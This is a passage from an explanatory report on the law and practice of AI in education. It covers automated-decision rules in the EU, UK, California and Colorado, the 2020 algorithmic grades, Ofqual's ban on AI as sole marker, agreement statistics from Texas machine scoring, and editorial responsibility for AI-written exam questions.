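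The analogy is also weaker when one organisation is responsible for the whole process. SCHUFA and the bank were each responsible for their own use of OQ's data, which is why the Court saw a gap. A university that hires a provider to mark essays on its instructions normally remains responsible for the marks, so students already know who is accountable. A court might then find it simpler to ask whether the lecturers' review was meaningful. The result could well be the same, since a lecturer who nearly always defers to the system is probably not really reviewing the work.

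A testing company that scores an English exam by machine and sends the results to universities is much closer to SCHUFA. If universities reject almost everyone below a certain score, the score plays the determining role, even though an admissions officer signs each rejection. The company itself would then need one of the three exceptions, and candidates could ask it to explain their scores.

### What the UK requires of a reviewer

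The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The EU test is now much the same, but it comes from guidelines rather than legislation.

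The consequences differ more. British organisations may now take significant automated decisions without fitting them into one of three exceptions, as long as they tell people about the decision, let them make representations, offer human intervention and let them contest the outcome. The law still restricts decisions based on sensitive data, which could include a grade predicted from a learner's health records. An exam board could therefore automate some grades under UK data protection law that it could not under Article 22, but Ofqual separately bars AI as a sole marker in regulated qualifications.

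The most detailed account of meaningful human involvement is a draft from March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO, or Information Commissioner's Office, was then the UK's data protection regulator, and ADM stands for automated decision-making. Under the draft, a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
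- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

A teacher fails the last of these conditions if she sees the proposed mark but not the essay, or if she has the essay but only enough time to glance at the score. A teaching assistant who must ask permission to change a mark probably lacks the authority, however carefully she reads. The review must also happen before the organisation applies the decision to the person, and the organisation should record how the reviewer took part.

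The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision. The ICO rejects spot checks because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. In Texas, people review a quarter of the engine's scores. If the UK used the same arrangement, the other three quarters would be solely automated, even if the sample showed that the engine was accurate.

The draft is less strict about what counts as a decision. In the ICO's view, an automated system that only applies a simple rule set by a person is not making its own decision. This seems to cover a machine that checks multiple-choice answers against an examiner's key, but not one that judges how persuasive an essay is.

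The ICO's list of decisions that may have a significant effect includes both "awarding grades" and "personalised learning". An app that picks the next fractions exercise is unlikely to have such an effect, though one that keeps a child on easier material for a year might. The European Commission's draft guidelines leave most adaptive tutors outside the AI Act's high-risk class, so a tutoring product could avoid the strictest rules in the EU and still face questions in the UK.

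None of this is final. The consultation closed on 29 May, and an August briefing from the law firm Arnold & Porter, *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), still gave that summer as the expected date for the finished guidance. A new body, the Information Commission, replaced the ICO on 30 September. Its mid-November report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still called the guidance "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice, which must cover children's data, should follow in 2027. The code will have more force than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account.

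Arnold & Porter stresses that the UK duties fall on the organisation that uses an AI tool's output to make a decision, whoever built the tool. It also reports the ICO's finding that many employers probably relied on solely automated decisions in recruitment, and that several did not know or did not acknowledge it. Schools could easily be in the same position. A head teacher may believe that staff review every AI mark without having checked how long they spend on each one.

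### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but two states have rules due to apply from 1 January 2027. California's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Under the regulation, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

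This is close to the British test, and a reviewer who passes one will usually pass the other, though the British draft puts more emphasis on timing and record-keeping. The consequences of failing also differ. Californians gain rights to opt out in certain contexts and to find out how the technology was used, according to the National Law Review.

The Californian rules cover education, but they do not apply to most schools. The state's privacy regulator, the CPPA, has explained that the duties apply when a "business" uses the technology to make a significant decision. California's privacy statute defines a business as a for-profit organisation that meets certain thresholds, such as a minimum revenue. This generally excludes public schools, state universities and non-profit colleges, though the rules could apply to a large for-profit college or testing company.

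On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced Colorado's 2024 AI law before that law took effect. The new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, a lower threshold than California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). A teacher who reads every essay carefully may still give weight to the mark the system proposes, so her review would not necessarily take the system outside the law. The law's duties are lighter than those in the 2024 law and centre on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

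The start date could still be delayed, because the AI company xAI has challenged the law in court. The law covers education (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *Colorado rewrites its AI law before it takes effect*, 2026), but it is uncertain whether public schools have duties under it.

| Rules | What brings a decision under them | Effect of a real human review first | Apply from | Schools and universities |
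|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Solely automated, with a significant effect | Usually outside, but see SCHUFA | May 2018 | Public and private |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | No meaningful human involvement, with a significant effect | Outside | February 2026 | Public and private |
| California | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Outside | January 2027 | Mostly larger for-profit ones |
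| Colorado | Technology materially influences a consequential decision | May still be covered | January 2027, unless delayed | Education covered; public schools uncertain |

### The calculated grades of 2020

All these tests are hardest to apply when people did a great deal of work but nobody reviewed the individual result. When the pandemic stopped exams in 2020, schools in England sent the exam boards a proposed grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. A statistical model approved by Ofqual then set the grades, relying heavily on earlier students' results at the same school, and the ranking decided which student received which grade. The model lowered nearly 40% of the A level grades that teachers had proposed. On 17 August, four days after results came out, Ofqual abandoned the model's grades, and students received their teachers' grade wherever it was higher.

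The International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs a school-leaving diploma in many countries, had a similar dispute. On 8 August, Norway's data protection regulator issued a draft decision ordering the IB to redo its grades (O'Hare and Amparbeng, *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*). The regulator objected to grades based on "school context" and "historical data", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020). The IB then adjusted its results and promised that nobody would receive a lower grade than before. Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities* recorded that the IB had insisted its model was not an algorithm and had declined to publish it. Article 22 covers automated processing of any kind, whether or not it is called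 an algorithm.

Ofqual maintained at the time that its model involved no automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board staff took part in deciding the grades. This argument has some merit, because ranking students involves judging each of them, far more than entering attendance figures does, and the model could not place a student above a classmate whom the teacher had ranked higher. In very small classes, the teacher's proposed grade generally stood, and those grades were human decisions on any reading.

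The argument is weaker for larger classes. The ICO's earlier guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, accepted that a process could be solely automated even if a person had entered the data. The 2026 draft repeats this and adds that designing or building a system doesn't count as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before the system decides anything about a particular person. Approving the model is hard to distinguish from designing it. Ofqual officials could judge whether the model produced a sensible national pattern of results, but they couldn't tell from that whether a particular student deserved a particular grade.

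The teachers knew the students but had to submit their rankings before the model produced any grades. They could influence the grades but could not review or change them before results day. Under the ICO's draft criteria, most of the English grades would therefore probably count as solely automated. The SCHUFA reasoning supports the same conclusion, since the boards went further than drawing strongly on the model's output and issued it as the grade. But both the draft and the ruling came years later, and Ofqual withdrew the grades before a court could decide the question.

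Today, the same conclusion would have different effects in the EU and the UK. In the EU, the grades would need a law that authorises them and sets safeguards, or another exception. In the UK, data protection law would allow them if students received the four safeguards. Grades allowed under either rule could still be unfair. The GDPR requires fair processing and accurate data even when a person makes the decision, so a regulator like Norway's can object to a grade without proving that it was automated.

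The boards could have made the grades human decisions by sending them back to schools in July and authorising someone there with access to the students' work to correct them. But teachers would probably have restored many of their own higher grades, and Ofqual had adopted the model largely to prevent that kind of grade inflation.

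## Human judgement in marking

Ofqual's ban on AI as a sole marker is stricter than UK data protection law, because an awarding organisation that marked by AI alone would break the ban even if it told every candidate and offered a human review on request. The ban also extends beyond national exams. Gateway Qualifications applies it to all of its qualifications, including those that schools and colleges mark themselves. A college tutor who has a chatbot mark a portfolio for one of these courses and submits the marks without reading the work breaks the ban.

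### Where the rule comes from

Ofqual applied its existing definition of an assessor as a person who makes judgements, rather than writing a new rule for AI. Williamson also points to Ofqual's General Conditions, the rules that awarding organisations must follow, which require assessors to understand the marking criteria and apply them accurately and consistently. Williamson writes that large language models lack true semantic understanding. That claim is disputed, but software doesn't meet Ofqual's definition either way, because it isn't a person.

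Under the definition, awarding organisations can't currently use AI as a sole marker, but the definition doesn't justify that restriction, and Ofqual could change it. Ofqual gave its policy reason in 2024, when it said it was taking a precautionary approach, meaning it will not wait for evidence of harm before forbidding AI marking.

Some machine marking has always been acceptable. Ofqual's 2024 policy describes AI as adaptive and autonomous, and contrasts it with computer-based marking, in which human experts set the marking matrix and the system can't depart from it. A program that checks multiple-choice answers against a key is therefore not AI for this purpose. A program that has learned from thousands of marked essays but no longer adapts while it marks is harder to classify. No expert wrote its rules and it produces marks without a person, so Ofqual would probably call it AI.

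The word "sole" allows AI some role in marking, though perhaps less than it seems to. In one passage, Williamson writes that AI as "a sole or primary marker" would not comply. The word "primary" matters if AI marks first and an examiner then checks every script. Ofqual's definition of an assessor includes a person who reviews marking, so a thorough review might be enough, but it might not be if AI can't be the primary marker either. Williamson treats how much human involvement accountability requires as an open regulatory question. An awarding organisation with such a plan would be wise to consult the innovation service that Ofqual set up in 2023 for these queries.

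In the working paper, Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for AI marking in high-stakes exams, with the right safeguards, but finds that the current evidence does not support a general case. An awarding organisation would therefore need evidence for its own qualification, candidates and types of question. Gathering this evidence is easier to justify when similar tasks come up every year for similar candidates, which favours large, stable qualifications over small vocational ones.

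Ofqual updated its AI policy on 16 July 2026, at the request of the ministers for education, science and business. It kept its approach and its five objectives, which include fairness for students and public confidence, but changed the emphasis. The 2024 summary described both new opportunities and new risks, especially for coursework. The summary published with the update says that AI, used responsibly, can improve efficiency and productivity and promote growth. The update also covers question writing and invigilation. RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* says some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow. RM sells a digital assessment platform and is adding AI marking to it, so it has reason to want looser rules.

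### Five ways to divide the marking

An exam board can divide marking between AI and examiners in several ways. The last column below applies Ofqual's rule to each design, but Ofqual has not ruled on all of them.

| Design | Whose mark the learner receives | Likely position in England |
|---|---|---|
| AI marks, a person re-marks every script | The person's | Unclear, because AI may be the primary marker |
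| AI marks, people re-mark some scripts | The AI's, unless a person re-marked the script | Not allowed for the other scripts |
| People mark, AI checks | The person's | Allowed, and Ofqual supports trials |
| AI and people share the judgement | A combined mark | Unclear |
| AI marks, people monitor the statistics | The AI's | Not allowed |

When people mark and AI checks, the AI can look for scripts where its own mark is far from the examiner's, or for unusual answers that a senior examiner should see. Williamson calls this kind of quality assurance promising. It adds to the cost of marking, since the board still pays for every human mark, but it could replace some of the checking that senior examiners do now. If the AI overlooks a bad mark, the learner is no worse off than without the AI check.

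An examiner and an AI can share the judgement in different ways. If a board averages an examiner's mark with the AI's, a person has judged every script and the AI is clearly not the sole marker. If the AI marks the short answers and examiners mark the essays, a person has contributed to each candidate's total, but no person has judged the short answers. The definition of an assessor concerns marking, so it seems more natural to apply the rule to each answer than to the total. The second arrangement would then break the rule.

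Re-marking only some scripts saves the most money while keeping examiners involved, but the result depends heavily on how the board chooses which ones to re-mark. Texas has used this approach on millions of answers a year and has published unusually detailed results.

### How Texas scores an answer

The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) sets out the procedure for scoring open-ended answers in English. The automated scoring engine learns to score each question separately from answers that people have already scored, then scores every new answer. When a trained person also scores an answer, the human score overrides the engine's. People score all the answers in the Spanish-language tests.

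Human scorers in Texas don't see the engine's score, so they can't simply accept it, and the Texas Education Agency can compare two independent scores. The agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* gives the reasons for sending answers to people that spring, when the engine handled 9.69 million answers in the reading and English tests.

| Why a person scored the answer | Answers | Share of all answers |
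|---|---|---|
| Random check | 927,000 | 9.6% |
| Unusual answer or score | 222,000 | 2.3% |
| Engine's confidence was low | 1,589,000 | 16.4% |
| All reasons | 2,738,000 | 28.2% |

Confidence here is a statistical prediction of whether the engine's score would match the final human score. Low-confidence answers are often on the border between two scores. The agency had sent these answers to people because it expected that the engine would not score them well, and its findings confirmed this.

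The agency is right that the engine does not learn from one answer to the next, but it leaves out a retraining step. A few days after the 2024 tests closed, the contractor retrained the engine on some of that spring's human scores and rescored all the answers. The agency reasoned that the new version would better reflect how students had written that year. A learner's reported score could therefore come from a version of the engine that did not exist when she took the test.

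Fixed rules gave zero to about one essay in ten, so no person looked at those essays. The rules covered blank pages, essays of eight words or fewer, refusals such as "I don't know", essays written mainly in Spanish, and essays that had copied at least 80% of their text from the passage, question or directions. In grade 3, where children are eight or nine, nearly 16% of essays got zero this way. Most of these decisions were probably right, and counting words takes no judgement. Ofqual might not regard these rules as AI, because people set them. But a teacher cannot tell from a zero whether a child wrote nothing or wrote a good paragraph in Spanish, and those two children may need different kinds of help.

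In England, the arrangement would fail for the more than 70% of answers that only the engine scored, even though the agency chose carefully which answers to send to people.

### What a rescore can tell

Neither the growth in rescoring requests nor the origin of the scores that went up shows whether the engine is reliable. Of the 13,300 reading scores that Texas raised in 2026, the engine had given 58% and people 42%. It doesn't follow that the engine is unreliable because it gave most of these scores, or that it is reliable because people, who score only about a quarter of the answers, gave far more than their share.

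The 64,489 requests are not broken down by whether they concerned the engine's scores or people's, so the table shows the result under three assumptions.

| If the engine had given this share of the challenged scores | Engine's scores raised | People's scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 17% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 72% | 17% | 31% |

Both rows use the same 13,300 corrections, but the engine looks worse in the top row and people look worse in the bottom one. Even the right row wouldn't show whether people or the engine score more accurately, because they score different kinds of answers. In 2024, 58% of the answers that went to people did so because the engine had low confidence in its own score. A second reader is more likely to disagree about a borderline answer, whoever scored it first.

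Districts also choose which tests to challenge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarises the Texas Tribune's reporting, a district pays $50 for each test whose score does not change, so it has reason to pick students who look under-marked or are close to a higher performance level. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 tests, and 34% of them rose in score, compared with about 21% statewide. Dallas's tests may have been scored less accurately, or its staff may have been better at choosing which to submit. The state also rescored essays automatically, without a fee, when a student was one point short of the next level.

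The published figures count only scores that rose. A district has no reason to challenge a score that is too generous, so those errors stay hidden. A higher score also does not prove that the original was wrong, because two trained readers often disagree about the same essay. Some of the 13,300 students may have had a more lenient reader the second time.

*STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026) reported that scores changed on fewer than 0.5% of open-ended reading answers, in a year when more than 3.2 million students took the tests. That rate is low mainly because districts requested only about one rescore for every 50 students, so it does not show how often the original scores were wrong. Rachel White, an education policy researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the surge in requests suggests teachers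 increasingly disagree with the scores, whether a machine or a person gave them. That seems a fair reading, though greater awareness of the process would produce the same surge.

A separate review in 2026 corrected about twice as many students' results. Menchaca reported in September that experts rechecked answers in which students type a number, word or phrase, none of which the engine had scored, and gave extra credit to 27,200 students across more than 1.6 million exams. The agency does this review every year without waiting for a request. If a scoring rule wrongly rejects an acceptable answer, one expert who notices can fix the result for everyone who gave it, including students whose districts would never have paid for a rescore.

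### Measuring agreement

The random check gives a better comparison between people and the engine, because nobody picked its answers for being difficult or promising. The comparison requires a measure of how closely the two sets of scores agree, and the usual measures can give very different impressions of the same marking.

Exact agreement is the share of answers that receive the same score from both markers. Agreement within one point also counts scores one point apart, so it is always at least as high. On a short scale, agreement within one point can be close to meaningless. If three essays deserve a 2, a 3 and a 4, and a machine gives all three a 3, its agreement within one point is 100% even though it has not distinguished between them. Its exact agreement is 33%.

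Quadratic weighted kappa was designed to expose this problem. It compares the disagreement between two markers with the disagreement that would arise by chance if each marker kept the same overall mix of scores but gave them to essays at random. The formula is:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that the first marker scored i and the second scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, which is the number of essays the first marker scored i, multiplied by the number the second scored j, and divided by the total number of essays. The weight w is the square of the gap between the scores, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one. Some versions divide the weights by a constant, which cancels out. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

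For the three essays, the gaps between the deserved scores and the machine's are 1, 0 and 1, and their squares add up to 2. The machine gave every essay a 3, so shuffling its scores would change nothing, and the disagreement expected by chance is also 2. Kappa is therefore 1 − 2/2 = 0. If the machine had instead given a 2, a 3 and a 3, the observed disagreement would be 1 and the expected disagreement 3, so kappa would be 0.67. Agreement within one point would be 100% in both cases.

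Kappa can make a machine's marking look better than it is, too. On a long scale, with essays that range from very weak to very good, a marker gets most of the kappa by scoring essays roughly right. The Texas essays, for example, each receive a score from 0 to 6 for their ideas, the sum of two readers' scores. In the random check, the engine's kappa for ideas was between 0.86 and 0.92 across the eight grades, far above the contractor's minimum of 0.70. But the engine gave exactly the same score as people on only 49% to 59% of essays, and it was at least two points away on 7% to 13%.

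Some of those larger gaps come from how Texas combines the human scores. When two readers are more than a point apart, an expert reads the essay and the agency doubles the expert's score, so the total is always even. Even so, a buyer told only that the kappa was 0.9 would probably not guess that about half of the essays had a different score.

Neither measure shows whether a marker is too generous. To check for that, the Texas contractor divides the difference between the engine's and people's average scores by the spread of the scores. On one grade 3 reading question worth two points, the engine averaged 0.91 and people 0.81. The result was close to the contractor's limit but within it. The appeals would not have revealed the engine's error because it favoured students.

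### How often people and the engine agree

Human markers disagree more than many learners would expect, and disagreement increases as questions become more open. The table shows exact agreement on individual markers' scores in the spring 2024 random check. Each range covers eight questions, one for each grade from 3 to 10.

| Type of answer | Two people | Engine and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer worth 1 point | 90–97% | 93–98% |
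| Short answer worth 2 points | 68–84% | 72–82% |
| Essay, grammar and spelling, scored 0–2 | 66–74% | 63–76% |
| Essay, ideas, scored 0–3 | 60–69% | 61–74% |

The engine matched human scores about as well as a second person did. Across all the short answers, it gave the same score as a person 87.1% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.86, while two people gave the same score 84.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. But on a grade 10 question about a reading passage, the engine agreed with people on 79.5% of answers, while two people agreed on 84.1%.

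There are three reasons to discount the engine's small lead. Cambium Assessment, the company that built the engine, also wrote the evaluation. For short answers, the evaluation compared the engine's scores with the final human scores, some of which an expert had corrected, but compared the first human reader's scores with those of an ordinary second reader. A machine as good as a second reader would therefore appear slightly better. The random sample also included answers that Cambium had used to retrain the engine, which made up on average 29% of the usable short answers and 17% of the essays.

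Cambium did test the engine on answers it had held back from training, and average agreement on short answers was slightly higher, at 87.8%. But those answers were probably easier, because the retraining data came mostly from answers on which two people had agreed. On this test, agreement on the grade 10 question fell to 77%, about seven points below the agreement between two people. That gap exceeds Cambium's limit of 5.25 points.

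Even with these allowances, the Texas figures make it hard to argue that the engine is much less consistent than the people it replaced. But Cambium trained that engine separately on marked answers to each question, so the figures are poor evidence about a teacher's chatbot. Williamson notes that the older type of system gives the same answer the same mark every time, while a large language model may not. A school can easily check this by submitting the same essay several times on different days, before it asks whether the marks are right.

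The e-Assessment Association cites a project in which AI marked tens of thousands of responses, agreeing with moderated marking on more than 91% and referring uncertain ones to examiners. How good that result is depends on the type of question. For the scoring engine used in Texas, 91% would be poor on one-point answers but excellent on essays. It also depends on whether the figure includes the responses referred to examiners, and whether agreement means the same mark or a close one.

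Williamson stresses that agreement with human markers does not by itself establish validity, meaning that a mark reflects what the exam is supposed to measure. The Texas engine uses features of writing such as spelling, sentence variety and text complexity, along with features related to meaning. Strong writers tend to do well on all of these, so an engine could predict the score for ideas fairly accurately while giving too much weight to style. Agreement would then fall once students learned to write long, varied sentences with little content. Averages can also hide poor marking for a small group. Cambium checked its results by sex, ethnicity, family income and whether students were still learning English, and concluded that the scoring was fair. However, Williamson cites other studies in which AI marking worked better for some groups than others.

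How a board should treat disagreement between AI and examiners also depends on the system's purpose. If the board wants AI to reproduce human marking, disagreement is an error. If it wants AI to improve on human marking, some disagreement is intended, and the board needs to compare the AI's marks with a better standard than ordinary examiners' marks, such as the agreed mark of several senior examiners. A provider that claims its system both agrees closely with ordinary examiners and marks better than they do should explain how it knows the marking is better.

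### Whether a mark needs a person's judgement

The accuracy figures weaken one case for Ofqual's rule, that people mark reliably and machines do not. There is another case, which doesn't depend on who agrees with whom:

1. A mark is a judgement of how far a piece of work meets the criteria.
2. To make that judgement, a marker has to understand the criteria and apply them to the work.
3. An AI system predicts the mark that a person would give, which is a different activity.
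4. Its output is therefore not a mark until a person has judged the work.

The third step describes the Texas engine well, since Cambium trained it to emulate human scorers and it chooses the most probable score. The step is less convincing for a large language model that is given a mark scheme and an essay it has never seen, and comments on how the essay meets each criterion. Williamson would still deny that such a model judges as a person does. But if its comments identify the right weaknesses and its marks follow from them, it is hard to say what is missing without relying on a theory of understanding that exam boards don't usually need.

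Some human marking involves little judgement. Williamson describes examiners' strategies as ranging from matching an answer against the mark scheme to evaluating a whole response. An examiner who checks whether a candidate wrote "photosynthesis" is matching, and Ofqual already accepts software that does the same with a fixed key. The argument for human judgement is strongest for essays, performances and open-ended projects, where good work can take a form that nobody expected when they wrote the mark scheme. Examiners also disagree most on these tasks, so a single examiner's judgement is least reliable there.

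The e-Assessment Association bases its reply on that unreliability. It argues that exam boards have never depended on one person's judgement, and that they use double marking, moderation and statistical checks because examiners get tired and drift from the standard. It would therefore judge AI by whether the whole process becomes more accurate and fair, not by whether the AI is perfect. The association represents technology providers as well as exam boards, and it takes its examples from its own awards rather than a random selection. Its argument is still a good answer to anyone who compares an imperfect machine with an ideal examiner.

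Two examiners who disagree by a point usually have different marking habits, and over a large exam some of their differences cancel out. A single AI system could make the same mistake on every script that uses a particular argument or dialect. An exam board that replaces many examiners with one system could therefore improve its average agreement and still expose some candidates to a larger, more consistent error. Having a second copy of the same system mark the scripts again would not reveal that error.

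Better accuracy also doesn't give candidates someone to question. Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told MPs that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they received a mark, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). He also said appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker. An examiner can usually point to the sentence that lost a mark. An AI system can produce an explanation too, but Williamson warns that the methods for explaining these systems can be misleading, so the explanation may not give the actual reason for the mark.

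Older systems, which score measurable features of the text, are easier for experts to interpret but may be less accurate. Cambium combined two models to score each part of an essay. The one it calls classical agreed with human readers less often than the other did on both parts of all eight essays. If this pattern is general, an exam board may have to choose between marks that are easier to explain and marks that are closer to its examiners'.

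The appeals argument shows only that a person must be available to judge the work when a candidate challenges the mark. Texas already provides that, since people do all the rescoring. To show that a person must mark every script in the first place, Ofqual would also have to argue that too many candidates with wrong marks will never appeal. The surge in Texas requests supports that claim.

Public confidence also matters. An opinion article in FE News describes qualifications as part of a social contract, worth only as much as the trust people place in them. On this view, Ofqual could reasonably keep human marking even if AI were slightly more accurate, because employers and universities have to trust the grades. But Williamson notes that some boards may adopt AI partly because candidates could perceive it as fairer, and the Texas disputes suggest that parents and teachers can lose trust in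 human scores as well.

A more practical reason to keep examiners is that AI marking needs them. Texas retrained its engine on human scores from that spring and checked it daily against other human scores. With fewer examiners, a board would have fewer people who know the standard well enough to train a system, notice when it drifts or decide an appeal. Williamson lists this loss of expertise among the risks of AI marking. Examiners become senior partly by marking large numbers of ordinary scripts, the ones a board would most like to hand over to AI.

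## Editorial responsibility for questions, textbooks and journals

An editor who approves an exam question or textbook chapter affects every learner who uses it, whereas an examiner judges one script at a time. Editorial responsibility means that a person or organisation exercises control over what it publishes and is accountable for it.

When AI drafts a biology chapter, the person with editorial responsibility decides such things as whether it should leave out evolution and whether 14-year-olds will misread its explanation of genes. That person can rewrite or refuse the chapter, and answers for the result. The copy-editor who corrects the grammar, the fact-checker who confirms the figures and the manager who approves the chapter for printing have jobs that look similar, but they can all do them well without anyone having made those decisions.

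Control and accountability don't always belong to the same person. A director may be liable for a book she has never read, even if a freelance editor with no liability rewrote half of it. The European Media Freedom Act, which covers broadcasters and the press, defines editorial responsibility by effective control over what appears, whether or not national law makes anyone liable. The European Commission (2026) puts more weight on accountability in its July guidelines on labelling AI content, looking for whoever holds "ultimate legal responsibility" for the publication.

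Exam boards are responsible for their questions, whoever wrote them. AQA, England's biggest exam board, was fined £350,000 after 56 errors were found in GCSE geography materials for blind and visually impaired pupils, according to Kenney (2026) in *AQA fined £350k for errors in braille assessment materials*. Ofqual also rebuked Pearson for preventable failures in an A level maths exam that tens of thousands of pupils took in 2025, as Booth (2026) reported in *Pearson rebuked over A-level maths paper failures*. A board that used AI to write its questions would presumably be just as responsible for them. Exam papers contained errors long before AI could write them, so a fair test of AI-written questions compares them with the ones boards actually produce.

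### From a draft to a live question

Suppose an editor asks an AI system for a multiple-choice question on photosynthesis for 15-year-olds. It returns "Which gas do plants take in from the air?", with carbon dioxide as the answer and oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen as the wrong options. The grammar is fine and the topic is on the syllabus. The table shows one way to divide the work on such a question.

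| Stage | What AI can do | What a person has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Write many versions in minutes | What the question should test |
| Content check | Match the question to a syllabus point | Whether it suits the level and the paper |
| Answer-key check | Answer the question separately | Whether another option is defensible |
| Fairness review | Flag rare words or stereotypes | Whether a difficulty belongs to the subject |
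| Trial with learners | Calculate the statistics | Whether to keep, change or drop the question |

The photosynthesis question fails the answer-key check because plants also take in oxygen for respiration, which makes two of the options defensible. An editor who answers the question before looking at the key is more likely to notice this. Asking the AI system to check its own key is a weaker test, because whatever caused the error the first time may cause it again.

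A fairness reviewer checks a biology question for difficulties that have nothing to do with biology. If the question includes a diagram, a blind candidate needs a description that contains the same information without giving away the answer. AI can draft the description, but a person who knows what the question tests has to decide what the description may reveal.

A trial can catch what the reviewers missed. One simple statistic is the discrimination index, which compares stronger and weaker learners:

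D = p(strong) − p(weak)

Here p is the share of each group that chose the keyed answer. If 55 of the 100 learners who did best on the rest of the test choose carbon dioxide, and 70 of the 100 who did worst also choose it, D is 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15. A good question has a clearly positive index, so a negative one suggests a fault in the question or its key. In this case, the stronger learners probably know about respiration. The index doesn't identify the fault, so a person still has to find it.

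English exam boards rarely run such trials. They can calculate the same index after the exam and give credit for both answers, but that doesn't help a candidate who lost five minutes choosing between them.

Some testing organisations have kept people in the later stages of test development even when AI writes all the material. Attali and colleagues (2022), in *The interactive reading task*, used a language model to write both the passages and the questions for a reading test. People reviewed the material, and learners tried out thousands of the questions in the practice version of the Duolingo English Test. The American *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) are more flexible and call for a review of test questions by expert judges, by statistical analysis or by both.

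Cheung, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT versus human in generating medical graduate exam multiple choice questions*, compared 50 questions from ChatGPT with 50 from university staff. Assessors who didn't know the source of each question rated the two sets similarly, though ChatGPT's questions scored slightly lower for relevance and varied more in quality. Models have improved greatly since then, so the ratings are out of date. But if quality still varies from one question to the next, an editor can't learn much about the remaining questions by checking a few.

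ChatGPT took about 20 minutes to write its questions, while the staff needed about three and a half hours. Checking 50 questions at ten minutes each would take an editor more than eight hours. Much of the time saved therefore depends on how quickly people can review the questions. A publisher that expects the whole process to take an hour has in effect decided not to review them properly.

Ofqual's position on AI-written questions is less definite than its position on marking. Ofqual says it bans AI as a sole marker, but the summary of its July 2026 update contains no similar ban on AI as a question writer. In that summary, Ofqual promises to "enable safe AI driven innovation and growth in the sector". Its precautionary approach, set out in 2024 and kept since, covers the design of qualifications as well as marking, but allows for new uses that comply with its rules.

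An English board can therefore probably use AI to draft questions if its specialists control what goes into the paper. Ofqual's public summary doesn't specify which of the five stages need a person. Chief regulator Sir Ian Bauckham said in a speech this summer that AI will have an important place in qualifications, "but we must remain in charge" (Dyson, 2026, *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*). He also wanted laws and regulations to make clear what AI "absolutely cannot" do, so firmer limits on question writing may follow.

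People in the testing field disagree about using AI to write questions. The e-Assessment Association notes that some entries for its awards already use AI to help develop questions, and it considers human oversight fundamental but not a reason to avoid innovation. Cipriano, Huggins-Manley and Lu (2026), in *You Can Use AI to Create Assessments in a Snap. You Shouldn’t*, urge caution about using AI to build tests as well as to score them. These positions differ less for a board with specialists to review every draft than for a teacher who needs a test by tomorrow morning and has nobody to check it.

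### An exam checker and an exam writer

European law contains little about AI-written questions. The closest example in the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems is an exam quality checker. After a teacher writes an exam, the system looks for grammatical errors, ambiguous wording and inconsistencies with the rubric, then suggests revisions. The Commission considers the checker exempt from high-risk status because it improves a completed human activity without changing the exam's core content or difficulty, and the teacher decides which suggestions to accept.

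The condition about difficulty is strict if read literally, because removing ambiguity often makes a question easier. If the checker suggested "Which gas do plants use in photosynthesis?", more of the strong learners would answer correctly. The Commission presumably means the difficulty the teacher intended, in which case the correction meets the condition. A checker that replaced questions because it rated them too easy would no longer fit the example.

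This exemption doesn't cover an AI system that writes the exam, because there is no finished human work for it to improve. Whether such a system needs an exemption at all is less clear. Writing a question doesn't evaluate anyone's learning, so a question generator seems to fall outside point 3(b) of Annex III. But the Commission placed the question checker within point 3(b) before exempting it, even though checking a question doesn't evaluate anyone either.

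In another example in the draft, the Commission exempts a tool that produces questions and topics for an educator assessing whether a student is ready for a course, because the tool itself doesn't decide the student's level. A provider could reasonably argue that drafting exam questions is preparatory in the same way. The argument would be much weaker if the same product also marked the answers, since the Commission would probably assess the whole product together.

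If the generator isn't high-risk, any duty to check its questions before learners answer them has to come from an exam regulator, a contract or the publisher's own standards.

### When published text needs a label

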